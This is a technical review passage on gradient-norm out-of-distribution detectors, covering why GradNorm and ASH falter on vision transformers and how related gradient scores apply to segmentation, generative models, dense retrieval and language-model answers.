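TorchVision trained both of its transformers with label smoothing and mixed images. Label smoothing lowers the true class's target probability from 1 and spreads the difference evenly over the other classes. At a strength of 0.1 with 1,000 classes, the true class gets 0.9001 and each other class gets 0.0001. An output that matches this target has V = 1.798, compared with 1.998 for complete certainty.

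The lower value matters because of what V measures. The gaps between p and the uniform target add up to zero, so V is twice the total amount by which some classes exceed 1/C. With 1,000 classes, any probability above 0.001 counts towards this total, whether one class has it or fifty classes share it. Here are three possible outputs:

| Output | Maximum softmax | V |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: matches the smoothed target | 0.90 | 1.798 |
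| Unfamiliar: 0.50 on one class, 0.009 on each of 50, 0.05 spread over the rest | 0.50 | 1.798 |
| Unfamiliar: 0.50 on one class, 0.0095 on each of 50, 0.025 spread over the rest | 0.50 | 1.848 |

MSP ranks all three correctly. V can't separate the first two and ranks the third as the most familiar. Without label smoothing, a confident familiar image would have a V close to 1.998, higher than both of the others. Label smoothing can therefore make V reverse the order of some images even when they all have the same U.

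It is unknown whether this happens often on real images. The outputs of TorchVision's ViT-B/16 contain good information about whether an input is familiar, since GEN, which uses only the softmax probabilities, has a far-OOD AUROC of 91.35% on it. If V fails on this model, the cause is how V summarises the probabilities.

Training on mixed images has little direct effect on V. Mixup blends two images and CutMix pastes part of one onto another, and both split the target probability between the two classes. For an even split, V is 1.996, almost the same as when one class has all the probability. Mixing could still affect GradNorm through the features, which Krumpl and colleagues found to be more compressed in networks trained with strong regularization of this kind.

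Some evidence suggests that changing the training recipe can reduce a detector's performance to near chance, even when the architecture stays the same. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) tested the energy score on a ResNet-50 labelled V2, TorchVision's name for weights from a newer recipe that includes label smoothing and mixed images. The average AUROC over OpenOOD's five ImageNet sets was 52.52%, and no set was above 55%. The corresponding average for the older ResNet-50 weights in OpenOOD is 84.04%.

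This result is only indirect evidence about GradNorm, because the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits and V does not. But it suggests that the transformer architecture itself is not why scores that worked on older networks fail. Researchers could measure how much of the reversal comes from the training recipe by training one ViT-B/16 with label smoothing and image mixing and another without them, then measuring U and V separately.

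### Why ASH fails on the same models

ASH, the activation-pruning detector that beat GradNorm on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, also fails on TorchVision's transformers. Oh and colleagues measured its near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs at 53.20% and 51.56% on ViT-B/16, and at 46.64% and 44.34% on Swin-T. ElAraby and colleagues, who obtained nearly the same figures, contrast ASH and GradNorm with their own detector and suggest that such methods may be more sensitive to the specific features of convolutional networks.

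Pasarkar and Dieng give a more specific reason for SCALE, a detector related to ASH. Its justification assumes that the average activation is higher on familiar images, which they point out need not hold for transformers. For non-negative features, a higher average activation is equivalent to a larger U, so GradNorm benefits from the same pattern. In a ViT, layer normalization sets the average activation to zero for every image before applying the learned scale and shift.

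But ASH can fail where GradNorm does well. On the ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, ASH had AUROCs of only 54.09% and 56.24%, so it must have at least one problem that GradNorm doesn't share.

Negative features are a likely reason for ASH's fall in the rankings on vision transformers. If ASH keeps only the largest value of h = (3, −3, 1, −1), it discards the −3, although that feature may affect the class scores just as much as the 3. ASH also uses the sum of the activations to set the new scale, and that sum is zero here. In a network whose features are never negative, small values do mean little activity. U takes absolute values, so it keeps both large features. No published experiment tests this explanation for ASH.

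*GROOD* shows that gradients can work on these transformers. ElAraby and colleagues compute the average feature vector of each class and add one "OOD prototype" built from synthetic features. They convert the distances from h to all these points into probabilities, then take the gradient of a loss with respect to the OOD prototype instead of the network's weights. The L2 length of this gradient is the probability assigned to the OOD prototype, so it is not multiplied by the size of h. The final score is the distance from this gradient to the nearest gradient of a training image.

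On ViT-B/16, this method reached 76.47% on near-OOD and 90.84% on far-OOD, and on Swin-T it reached 76.10% and 88.90%. These results show that gradient scores can work on transformers. They don't prove that U causes GradNorm's poor performance, because the method also uses training data and a different set of probabilities.

### A comparison across networks and training methods

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a fine-tuned ViT. The ID sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. For VGG-13, they also varied the training method, using ordinary cross-entropy and two methods that train the network to indicate uncertainty, and trained each combination with five random seeds.

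The study used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to turn every image into a vector. It then sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups by the distances between datasets in that vector space, rather than by judgment. The study used CLIP only to measure these distances, so it adds no GradNorm result for CLIP as a classifier.

The main measure was AUGRC, which averages the rate of undetected failures over all thresholds. For the OOD tests, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the ID images that the classifier got right, although wrong answers on ID images usually count as failures too. For each setting, they then used rank tests to find a leading group of scores with no statistically significant differences between them.

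On the fine-tuned ViTs, GradNorm reached the leading group in only one setting, far-OOD with TinyImageNet as the ID set. Scores that measure how badly a feature vector fits the main directions of the training features did better overall. On VGG-13, scores that compare features with the class weights, decision boundaries or nearby training examples usually led on far-OOD images.

A simple filter on the features improved GradNorm considerably on the ViTs. It finds the main directions of variation for each class in the training data, then keeps only the part of h that lies along the directions of the predicted class. With the filter, GradNorm joined the leading group in four settings instead of one and improved in 25 of 32 paired comparisons. This was the largest gain from this kind of filtering reported for logit-based scores and GradNorm on ViTs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that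 fine-tuned ViTs retain information from pretraining that is irrelevant to the new classes, and that the filter removes it. The filter requires training data, which GradNorm otherwise does not need.

They connect the differences between networks to neural collapse, in which, among other things, the last layer's weights align with the class averages. Converted to a similarity where 1 means perfect alignment, their measurements are 0.94 to 0.98 for VGG-13 but only 0.37 to 0.57 for the ViTs. ViTs with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar detector rankings, with a correlation of 0.70, and the association remained after they controlled for the classifier's ID performance.

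These ViTs show weaker collapse, which tends to favour gradient-based scores. This is consistent with GradNorm's good results on Oh and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model, but it doesn't explain the reversed rankings on ImageNet. The study's main experiments leave out TorchVision's ImageNet transformers, and a correlation can't show that collapse causes the change in rankings.

Users also still can't predict from these measurements when GradNorm will fail on a transformer. The model that chose detectors successfully for ResNet-18 did no better than a random shortlist of the same size on the fine-tuned ViTs and on 47 ImageNet networks. For now, anyone using GradNorm on a new transformer has to check the direction of the score on some OOD images first, which removes much of the appeal of a method meant to work without OOD images.

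## 2023 to 2026: segmentation, generative models and text retrieval

Outside image classification, researchers have used weight-gradient norms to find unknown objects in street scenes, detect unfamiliar images with generative models, and flag documents that a search system handles badly. The segmentation and retrieval methods treat a large norm as a sign of unfamiliar input, the opposite of GradNorm's interpretation. The generative-model method flags norms that are unusually large or small.

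### A score for every pixel

*Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Maag and Riedlinger, 2023) applies gradient norms to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. In an example from the paper, a network trained on street scenes labelled a sloth crossing a road as part vegetation, part terrain and part person. The method scores each pixel by the norm of the gradient of that pixel's cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of the last convolution. A large norm marks the pixel as unfamiliar.

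Maag and Riedlinger avoid running a separate backward pass for each pixel, which would take about a million passes per image. Segmentation networks commonly end in a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same linear layer to each pixel separately. Because the loss covers a single pixel, only one position contributes to the gradient, and GradNorm's factorization still holds. The score is the norm of the pixel's feature vector times the norm of the loss's derivative with respect to its logits, so a few tensor operations after the forward pass can score the whole image.

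Gradient-norm scores add about 1% to the time of a forward pass. On one GPU, a forward pass took 3.02 seconds per frame with a WideResNet backbone and 1.08 seconds with a SEResNeXt. Computing the scores for two different targets raised these times to 3.05 and 1.09 seconds. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off, took 7.52 and 2.31 seconds.

The two targets are the pixel's predicted class and a uniform distribution over the classes. Maag and Riedlinger expect the uniform-target gradient to be large on unknown objects, where every label is about equally unlikely. This can't be right for the true gradient, which is zero when the output is uniform.

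Their score can still behave as they expect, because the published formula contains an error. It gives the derivative at logit k as p_k × (1 − t_k), whereas the correct derivative is p_k − t_k. With the uniform target, the output term is then the norm of p itself, times a constant, instead of the norm of p − u. Here are both versions for 19 classes, the usual number for the Cityscapes street scenes on which they trained, with the constant left out:

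| Output term | All probability on one class | Even split over four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula, L0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Published formula, L1 | 1 | 1 |
| Published formula, L2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| True gradient, L0.5 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| True gradient, L1 | 1.89 | 1.58 |
| True gradient, L2 | 0.97 | 0.44 |

Under the published formula, the term rises with uncertainty for exponents below 1 and falls for exponents above 1. At 1 it is constant, so the score measures only the size of the features. The formula's error has less effect when the target is the predicted class. With the L1 norm, the formula then gives half the true value for every pixel, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

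### Results on SegmentMeIfYouCan

SegmentMeIfYouCan is a public benchmark for segmenting unknown objects in road scenes. Its main metric is AuPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and recall is the share of unknown-object pixels that the detector flags. Random guessing gets an AuPRC equal to the share of unknown pixels, which can be well under 1%. On this benchmark, FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the detector finds 95% of the unknown ones.

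Maag and Riedlinger submitted the uniform-target score with the L0.5 norm. These are the results in percent, with AuPRC first and FPR95 second:

| Dataset | Maximum softmax | Softmax entropy | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 30.1 / 33.2 | 52.0 / 30.0 | 69.3 / 9.8 |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 5.6 / 40.5 | 14.0 / 39.3 | 26.9 / 36.6 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 28.0 / 72.1 | 31.6 / 71.9 | 42.8 / 56.4 |
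| RoadObstacle21 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 20.6 / 16.3 | 16.5 / 19.7 |

The gradient score was clearly better on three datasets, and entropy was better on RoadObstacle21. The RoadAnomaly21 result comes from the SEResNeXt network and the other three from the WideResNet. With the WideResNet, the RoadAnomaly21 result was 36.7 / 61.4, still better than entropy. Methods that retrain with examples of unknown objects can do far better. One of them, Maximized Entropy, had an AuPRC of about 85% on both RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21.

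The choice of norm strongly affected the results, as the published formula predicts. With the uniform target and the L2 norm, FPR95 on LostAndFound was 100.0% on both networks. With the L1 norm, for which the formula depends only on feature size, the WideResNet's AuPRC was 57.7% on LostAndFound but 0.8% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, which uses the same image collection. The original LostAndFound labels cover only the road and the obstacles on it, whereas the Fishyscapes labels include the rest of the scene. Unknown objects therefore seem to have larger features than bare road, but not larger than other things in the street.

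Maag and Riedlinger compared five norms on these same four datasets, so the results for L0.5 may be slightly optimistic. They also tried the second-to-last layer, for which they derived a similar closed form. With the uniform target and L0.5, this lowered the WideResNet's AuPRC on LostAndFound from 69.3% to 0.5%. A likely reason is that the error signal reaching that layer is an average of the classes' weight vectors, weighted by their probabilities. When the network is uncertain, these vectors partly cancel, so the norm is small where it should be large.

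The scores also help find ordinary mistakes. On Cityscapes, Maag and Riedlinger used hand-made features based on the softmax output to predict which segments were false positives. Adding gradient features raised the AUROC by up to 1.02 points. They conclude that the gradients contain information that the softmax output lacks. This fits the factorization, since feature size is not part of the softmax output.

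### The gradient of a log-likelihood

A generative model's loss involves no label, so it needs no target. The model learns a probability density over images, and training raises the log-likelihood, log p(x), of the training images. Log-likelihood often fails as a familiarity score. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10's objects and animals tend to assign higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images.

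In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Sam Dauncey and colleagues use the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the model's weights instead. One advantage is that this gradient doesn't depend on how the image is encoded. Converting 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue to hue-saturation-value loses essentially no information, yet it changed their log-likelihoods by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. An earlier study found an average gap of only 1.07 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The gradient is unchanged because the term that the conversion adds to log p(x) doesn't involve the weights.

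Dauncey and colleagues start from the intuition that a trained model is near an optimum, so familiar images should have small gradients and unfamiliar images large ones. A single norm over the whole network would be a poor test because typical gradient sizes differ so much between layers. Suppose the squared norm is usually 1,000,000 ± 100,000 in one layer and 1 ± 0.1 in another. An image with a value of 3 in the second layer is 20 standard deviations above that layer's mean, but it raises the total by only two parts in a million.

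They therefore compute one squared L2 norm per layer, which gives 1,353 numbers for Glow, a type of model called a normalizing flow, and 276 for a diffusion model. They take the logarithm ℓ_j of each number and measure its mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j on familiar images held out from training. Treating the layers as independent normal variables gives a joint density, and the score is its negative logarithm:

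S(x) = (ℓ_1 − μ_1)²/(2σ_1²) + … + (ℓ_J − μ_J)²/(2σ_J²) + constant

A high score means an unfamiliar image. The score squares each layer's deviation, so a layer whose log norm is three standard deviations too low adds 4.5, the same as one that is three too high. Dividing each deviation by σ_j puts all layers on the same scale.

Statistical theory gives a reason to distrust small norms as well as large ones. If the weights are at their best fit and the gradient is suitably rescaled, its squared length over k weights follows a chi-squared distribution, with mean k and standard deviation √(2k). For a layer with 20,000 weights, the mean is 20,000 and the standard deviation is 200. A familiar image should have a value near 20,000, so 15,000 is as odd as 25,000. The correct rescaling uses the Fisher information matrix, which would take about 7,700 terabytes to store for the Glow model. Dauncey and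 colleagues found that the matrix's diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others. They replaced the matrix with a multiple of the identity in each layer, which reduces the measure to the ordinary L2 norm.

The independence assumption is only roughly true, because neighbouring layers have strongly correlated norms. The score therefore counts some evidence more than once, although the correlation fades quickly as layers get further apart.

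### Comparison with the typicality test

The typicality test also looks for deviations in both directions, but it uses only one number per image. Its score is the distance between log p(x) and the average log-likelihood of held-out familiar images. Dauncey and colleagues trained models on each of five image sets and tested each model against the other four. GTSRB contains traffic signs, CelebA faces, and ImageNet32 shrunken ImageNet photographs. These are the AUROCs for single images, in percent, averaged over the four OOD sets:

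| Training set | Glow, typicality | Glow, gradients | Diffusion, typicality | Diffusion, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 84.8 | 98.0 | 83.2 | 97.6 |
| GTSRB | 61.1 | 94.8 | 50.3 | 66.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.6 | 72.1 | 67.1 | 56.5 |
| ImageNet32 | 53.7 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 50.1 |
| Average | 72.6 | 85.2 | 70.4 | 72.6 |

The gradient method did better on 17 of the 20 pairs with Glow, but on only 10 with the diffusion model, so the diffusion results favor neither method. They also rely on a substitute for the likelihood, because the full calculation takes about a minute per image. With a variational autoencoder that produced poor images, neither method scored above 67% on any pair.

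Scoring five images together raised the Glow averages substantially, to 96.9% for gradients and 84.5% for typicality. This assumes that all five images come from the same source, which a user may not know.

The weakest results are for models trained on varied photographs. Glow trained on ImageNet32 had an AUROC of 43.77% against CIFAR-10 and 29.97% against CelebA. Dauncey and colleagues argue that no meaningful boundary separates CIFAR-10 from ImageNet32. This is a reasonable explanation for the CIFAR-10 result, but it explains the CelebA result less well because CelebA contains only faces.

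Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, retested the same score on Glow and reported very different AUROCs for the same two pairs, 99.96% and 99.98%. They measured each layer's normal range on the ID test split, which also supplied the ID images they scored. Any overlap would make those images look more typical, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points. Image processing is another possible cause, since Dauncey and colleagues note that results in this field can depend on the image-resizing algorithm.

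The retest also casts doubt on the idea that the method works because training has reached an optimum. With SVHN as the training set, the AUROC against ImageNet32 was 98.3% after 10 epochs and 90.9% after 250. Montazeran and Köthe found that partly trained models mostly did at least as well as fully trained ones, and they suggest that the score responds mainly to simple features such as colours and textures. They seem to have picked the best epoch for each model from the test results, which favours partial training. Even so, if the method depended on reaching an optimum, the AUROC should have risen with further training, but it fell by seven points.

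### Documents that a retriever handles badly

A dense retriever is a search model that turns queries and documents into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. In *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?*, Dayoon Ko and colleagues illustrate how such a model can fail on new subjects with one that has learned "Willow" as the title of a Taylor Swift song and then receives documents about Google's quantum chip of the same name. Their method, GradNormIR, tries to flag such documents before anyone searches for them. They count a document as OOD if the retriever fails to return it among its top 100 results for a relevant query.

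GradNormIR uses InfoNCE, the contrastive loss that usually trains these models. For a query q, one relevant document d⁺ and several irrelevant ones d⁻, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + the sum of exp(s(q, d⁻)/τ) over the irrelevant documents) ]

where s is the cosine similarity and τ a temperature. This is the cross-entropy of a softmax over documents, with d⁺ as the correct class. With τ = 0.05, a relevant document at similarity 0.8 and four irrelevant ones at 0.5, the loss is 0.01. If the irrelevant documents are at 0.7, it is 0.43.

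A new collection comes with no queries or relevance labels, so Ko and colleagues make substitutes from the documents themselves:

- Each document serves as its own query, after the method sets a random 2% of its representation to zero.
- The eight documents nearest to it count as relevant.
- For each of these, four similar documents from outside the query's nearest neighbours count as irrelevant.

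The score is the L2 norm of the gradient over all the retriever's parameters, averaged over the eight relevant documents. A large value marks the document as OOD. The threshold is the typical norm of 3,000 documents from Natural Questions, a dataset all the tested retrievers had trained on. (The method section uses the median and the experiments use the mean.)

GradNormIR takes its labels from the retriever's own similarity judgments, much as the predicted-class norm takes its label from the classifier. The pseudo-labels in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* inspired this step. GradNormIR probably shares the weakness of the predicted-class norm, because the loss and its gradient can both be small if a retriever confidently groups the chip with songs.

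### When to update the retriever

Ko and colleagues tested four retrievers on ten datasets from BEIR, a benchmark for search models. They measured how often relevant queries retrieved the flagged documents, so a lower rate means better detection. These are the averages in percent. The baseline column shows the best of three other methods for each retriever, with the same number of flagged documents:

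| Retriever | All documents | Best baseline | GradNormIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 72.8 | 70.3 | 65.0 |
| Contriever | 66.2 | 63.9 | 61.5 |
| E5 | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.6 |
| GTE | 72.8 | 71.7 | 68.6 |

GradNormIR had the lowest average each time, but a few datasets account for most of the gain. For BGE, the rate fell from 59.7% to 31.5% on DBPedia and from 80.0% to 61.1% on Climate-FEVER, but only from 80.3% to 79.2% on the financial questions of FiQA. BGE's average rises to 67.7% without the similar, irrelevant documents, but only to 65.8% without the random masking.

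GradNormIR classifies a whole collection as OOD, and therefore as needing an update, if it flags more than half of the documents. Ko and colleagues fed the ten collections to Contriever one after another and retrained it only on those classified as OOD. Without updates, its performance fell to about 80% of what separately trained models achieved. With the six updates chosen by GradNormIR, it stayed near 90% and, from the sixth collection on, outperformed a retriever updated on every collection, so some updates apparently reduce performance.

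The rule remains in doubt, however. Ko and colleagues chose the 50% threshold by looking at these same datasets, and they tested only one order of arrival. Their appendix lists seven OOD collections, not six. In their table of flagged shares for the original Contriever, only SciFact exceeds 50%, at 50.2%, so it isn't clear how the rule led to six updates.

The method is also slow. Computing gradient norms for 15,000 documents with Contriever, a 110-million-parameter model, took two and a half hours on four GPUs. Scoring only a random 10% of a collection gave similar retrieval rates for the flagged documents, so sampling would make larger collections manageable.

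### Answers from language models

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, use a related score to predict whether a language model's answer is correct, rather than whether the question is unfamiliar. They average the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer, take the gradient of that average with respect to all parameters, and use the squared L2 norm of the gradient as the score. A large norm means that small random changes to the weights would change the average probability a lot. Wang and Ji make a similar argument for ExGrad.

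On its own, the score predicted correctness only slightly better than chance. Its AUROC, averaged over four models, was 52% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and 55% on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Adding a simple measure of output uncertainty raised these to 61% and 63%. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 69% and 55%. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a predictor on three of the models and tested it on the fourth, it did no better than chance, and the link between norm and correctness sometimes reversed. The sign of the link can therefore vary between language models, as it does between image classifiers.

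### Where the two factors survive

The segmentation score has exactly the same two factors as GradNorm, feature size and an output term. A detector can therefore score every pixel without computing a gradient, with either the published formula or the correct one.

GradNormIR shares only the output term with GradNorm. The derivative of InfoNCE with respect to the similarity scores is the gap between probabilities and target, divided by τ. Its L1 norm is 2(1 − p⁺)/τ, where p⁺ is the probability of the relevant document, so the whole gradient vanishes as p⁺ approaches 1. The rest of the gradient doesn't reduce to feature size, because the same encoder weights produce the vectors for the query and all the documents, and their contributions can add up or cancel. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on a vector's length, and its derivative with respect to the vector shrinks as the vector gets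 longer. Large features would therefore tend to lower this gradient, although they raise GradNorm's. The language-model score, which also covers all parameters, has no two-factor form either.

The log-likelihood score doesn't reduce to forward-pass quantities, because the model has no class probabilities and the score needs a norm from every layer. In a convolution with input a_s and error signal δ_s at position s, the squared L2 norm of the weight gradient is the sum of (a_s · a_t) × (δ_s · δ_t) over all pairs of positions s and t. With a single position, this is the product of the two vectors' squared lengths. With many, it also depends on how the inputs and error signals align across positions, and computing the error signals requires a backward pass. Outperforming typicality doesn't show that the backward pass is worth the extra computation, because typicality uses only the final likelihood.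 The sizes of each layer's activations, which the forward pass already provides, might work as well.
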